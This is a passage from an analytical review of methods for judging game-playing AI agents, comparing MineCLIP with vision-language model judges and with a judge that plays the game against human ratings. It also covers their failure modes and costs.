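All three judges had a higher average than MineCLIP, but none beat it by a wide margin in every category. MineCLIP tied with GPT-4o on mining, where recognising a particular block may be enough. It also beat MiniCPM on mining and, barely, on building. GPT-4o was the weakest of the three judges on crafting. So a vision-language judge isn't automatically better than a similarity score, and the choice of model matters a lot.

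The building result, 85 against 45, is the most relevant to abstract instructions, but it doesn't show which part of the method helped. GPT-4o is a much larger model than MineCLIP. It also used written criteria and received frames from the whole attempt together, while MineCLIP compared 16-frame windows with a sentence.

The test used only pairs in which one attempt was clearly better, so it didn't measure whether either method could detect that both attempts had failed, which an evaluator of a weak agent needs to know.

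*VLM-AR3L* provides a second direct comparison. Gemini 2.0 Flash did far better than MineCLIP on its image pairs, but the tasks were concrete, such as milking a cow. No published study seems to compare the two methods on judging whether an agent succeeded or failed at an abstract instruction.

### How closely the judges agree with people

In *Creative Agents*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023) tested a vision-language judge on instructions much like "build a beautiful house". They wrote 20 building instructions, including one for a huge volcano made of ice, and four agents attempted each. GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images, compared screenshots of the buildings in pairs and scored each building for correctness, complexity, visual quality and functionality. The researchers asked 49 people to do the same.

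GPT-4V chose the same building as the majority of people in 62.5% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Choosing the better building by overall score gave 67% agreement. Agreement on the four separate qualities ranged from 52%, barely better than chance, to 71%.

Under the bell-curve model used earlier for the paintings, 62.5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, which is as low as the correlations between CLIP and people in the painting study. The two studies are too different for a close comparison, but this result gives no reason to think GPT-4V judged buildings better than CLIP judged paintings.

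Zhang and colleagues nevertheless consider GPT-4V a reliable evaluator, partly because it and the human judges ranked the same two agents highest. But that ranking averages over 20 buildings per agent, so the agreement doesn't show that GPT-4V can judge whether a single building is good.

Zheng and colleagues got better results from a newer model, GPT-4o. They collected 227 human ratings of single attempts across about 50 tasks. GPT-4o's grades correlated with these ratings at 0.78 for task progress and 0.63 for creativity, slightly below the correlations between human raters (0.83 and 0.69).

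Their best-known figure, 91.5% alignment with human ratings, is the average of six F1 scores, one for each heading, on pairs of attempts. Task progress, the heading closest to success, scored lowest at 84. Creativity scored 100, even though its correlation on single attempts was the lowest. Choosing between two attempts when people have a clear preference is evidently much easier than grading one attempt.

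### The correlation of 0.988

Chen and Gao (2025), in *APT*, report the closest agreement between model and human scores. Their agent plans Minecraft buildings by writing code, and they gave it five tasks, from a simple wooden house to a two-floor mansion. GPT-4o scored the results on criteria such as correctness and functionality, and 22 people also scored them. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.988 and a Spearman correlation of 0.903.

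The number of people is less important here than the number of buildings, which Chen and Gao do not state. They compared two versions of the agent, one with a memory of earlier projects and one without, on five tasks. This suggests ten data points, and the Spearman correlation fits. For $n$ items without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. With ten items and squared differences that add up to 16, the result is 1 − 96/990, or 0.903. With only five items, the nearest possible value is 0.900.

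If there were ten points, the 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation is roughly 0.95 to 1.00, so the agreement is not just luck. But the buildings probably differed widely in quality. The memory raised scores by 47.3% on average, and even the agent with all its features scored 97.8% on the wooden house but 47.5% on a village house it had to copy from a picture.

A high correlation is easy to reach when the buildings vary widely in quality. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the buildings' true quality has a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation between score and quality is 30/√(30² + 5²), or 0.99. If true quality has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same judge's correlation is 0.71. The *APT* result shows that GPT-4o can tell a ruin from a good house, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o can choose between two good houses.

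### A judge that plays the game

A video often doesn't show the fact needed to judge whether the agent succeeded, so *FlashAdventure* (2025) lets the judge continue the game. The benchmark has 34 short adventure games in which the player must solve a mystery, escape from a room or reach some other ending. For most of the games, the researchers divided the story into 4 to 12 milestones.

The judge is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that can control a mouse and keyboard. It receives the list of milestones and takes over the game from the point where the agent stopped. If a milestone requires the agent to have discovered certain suspects, the judge can open the detective's notebook to check. In most games, it checks the milestones in order and stops at the first one the agent hasn't reached.

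The researchers compared the judge with people on 300 attempts, and it was right on 94% of them. The Pearson correlation was 0.9999, which, given 18 mistakes, suggests that most of the errors were small or that a few very large scores dominated the calculation.

This judge can find evidence that no recording contains, such as an item in a closed inventory. In Minecraft, a similar judge could walk around a house to check whether it has a back wall, or go inside to see whether it is hollow. However, a judge might accidentally complete a milestone while looking for evidence.

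The method worked well partly because the researchers knew in advance what counted as success. They chose games with existing walkthroughs, and three of them had to agree on each milestone. An instruction like "make the village safe" has no such walkthrough.

### Where the judges go wrong

The judge in *FlashAdventure* was less reliable when it had to count several things at once than when it checked one milestone at a time. Zheng and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's weak crafting result to the small details it had to notice. Minecraft's crafting menu is full of tiny pictures of items. A program that reads the inventory would avoid both problems.

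Vision-language models used as judges can also give a reward before the task is finished, as *Demo2Reward* (2026) reports. This resembles the case in which the similarity reward credited a robot arm for reaching the right position without opening the door. An agent rewarded early has no incentive to complete the last step.

*VLAW* (2026) found that a judge was too ready to answer "yes" when asked whether an attempt had succeeded. It reduced the problem by accepting a "yes" only if the model gave it a probability above 0.8. In an invented example, 20 of 100 attempts succeed. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge might pass 19 successes and 24 failures, so 56% of the attempts it passes are failures. With a threshold of 0.8, it might pass 15 successes and 6 failures, which lowers that share to 29% but misses five successes instead of one. The higher threshold is probably better for a reward, because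 false rewards did more damage than missing ones in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

The *MCU* results give another reason for caution, because an agent that receives no instructions scored almost as well as one that follows them. Zheng and colleagues used their judge to grade agents on a standard set of 100 tasks. STEVE-1, which follows written instructions, made 31.4% progress on the easier versions and 23.1% on the harder ones. VPT, which receives no instructions, made 29.1% and 23.0%.

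One explanation is that STEVE-1 follows most of these instructions badly. Another is that the tasks start with the right tools and materials, so an agent that just plays Minecraft will often do something relevant. The judge may also give partial credit too generously. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a progress score can be well above zero when the agent hasn't been told what to do.

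Training an agent on a judge's scores brings back the circularity that affected MineCLIP. The SIMA Team adjusted Gemini's scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of attempts, then used Gemini to score attempts from 0 to 100, counting 50 or more as success. They then trained their agent on its own scored attempts in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game. The agent passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks at first but eventually passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players.

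Gemini supplied both the training scores and the final grades, so the agent may partly have learned what Gemini rewards. The scoring instructions also penalise unnecessary actions, which could lower the score of a person who completes the task in a relaxed way. A separate test provides better evidence that the agent really improved. The team gave it instructions by hand, and it got much further through the game than the untrained version, building a shelter within an hour.

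### What each method costs

Reading the game state takes almost no work per attempt, but someone has to write the code first. Ouyang and colleagues had to select and connect 233 facts for 34 games, and a new kind of task may need new ones. The SIMA Team's text checks also take manual work to write, but they then run automatically on any number of attempts.

Human judgement costs about the same for the thousandth attempt as for the first. On 30 samples, Zheng and colleagues found that their automated judge was 8.1 times cheaper than human raters and 4.8 times faster. People can't be the only source of reward for training, because having five people each spend a minute on every one of 100,000 attempts would take more than 8,000 hours of work.

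A judge that plays the game needs a new model response for almost every click. When Ouyang and colleagues ran two vision-language models as game agents in real time, each step took between 2.4 and 6.4 seconds. At that speed, a judge that needs 20 steps to inspect a house would take between 48 seconds and about two minutes. CLIP can score a frame in about 5 milliseconds, so it could score about 24,000 frames in two minutes.
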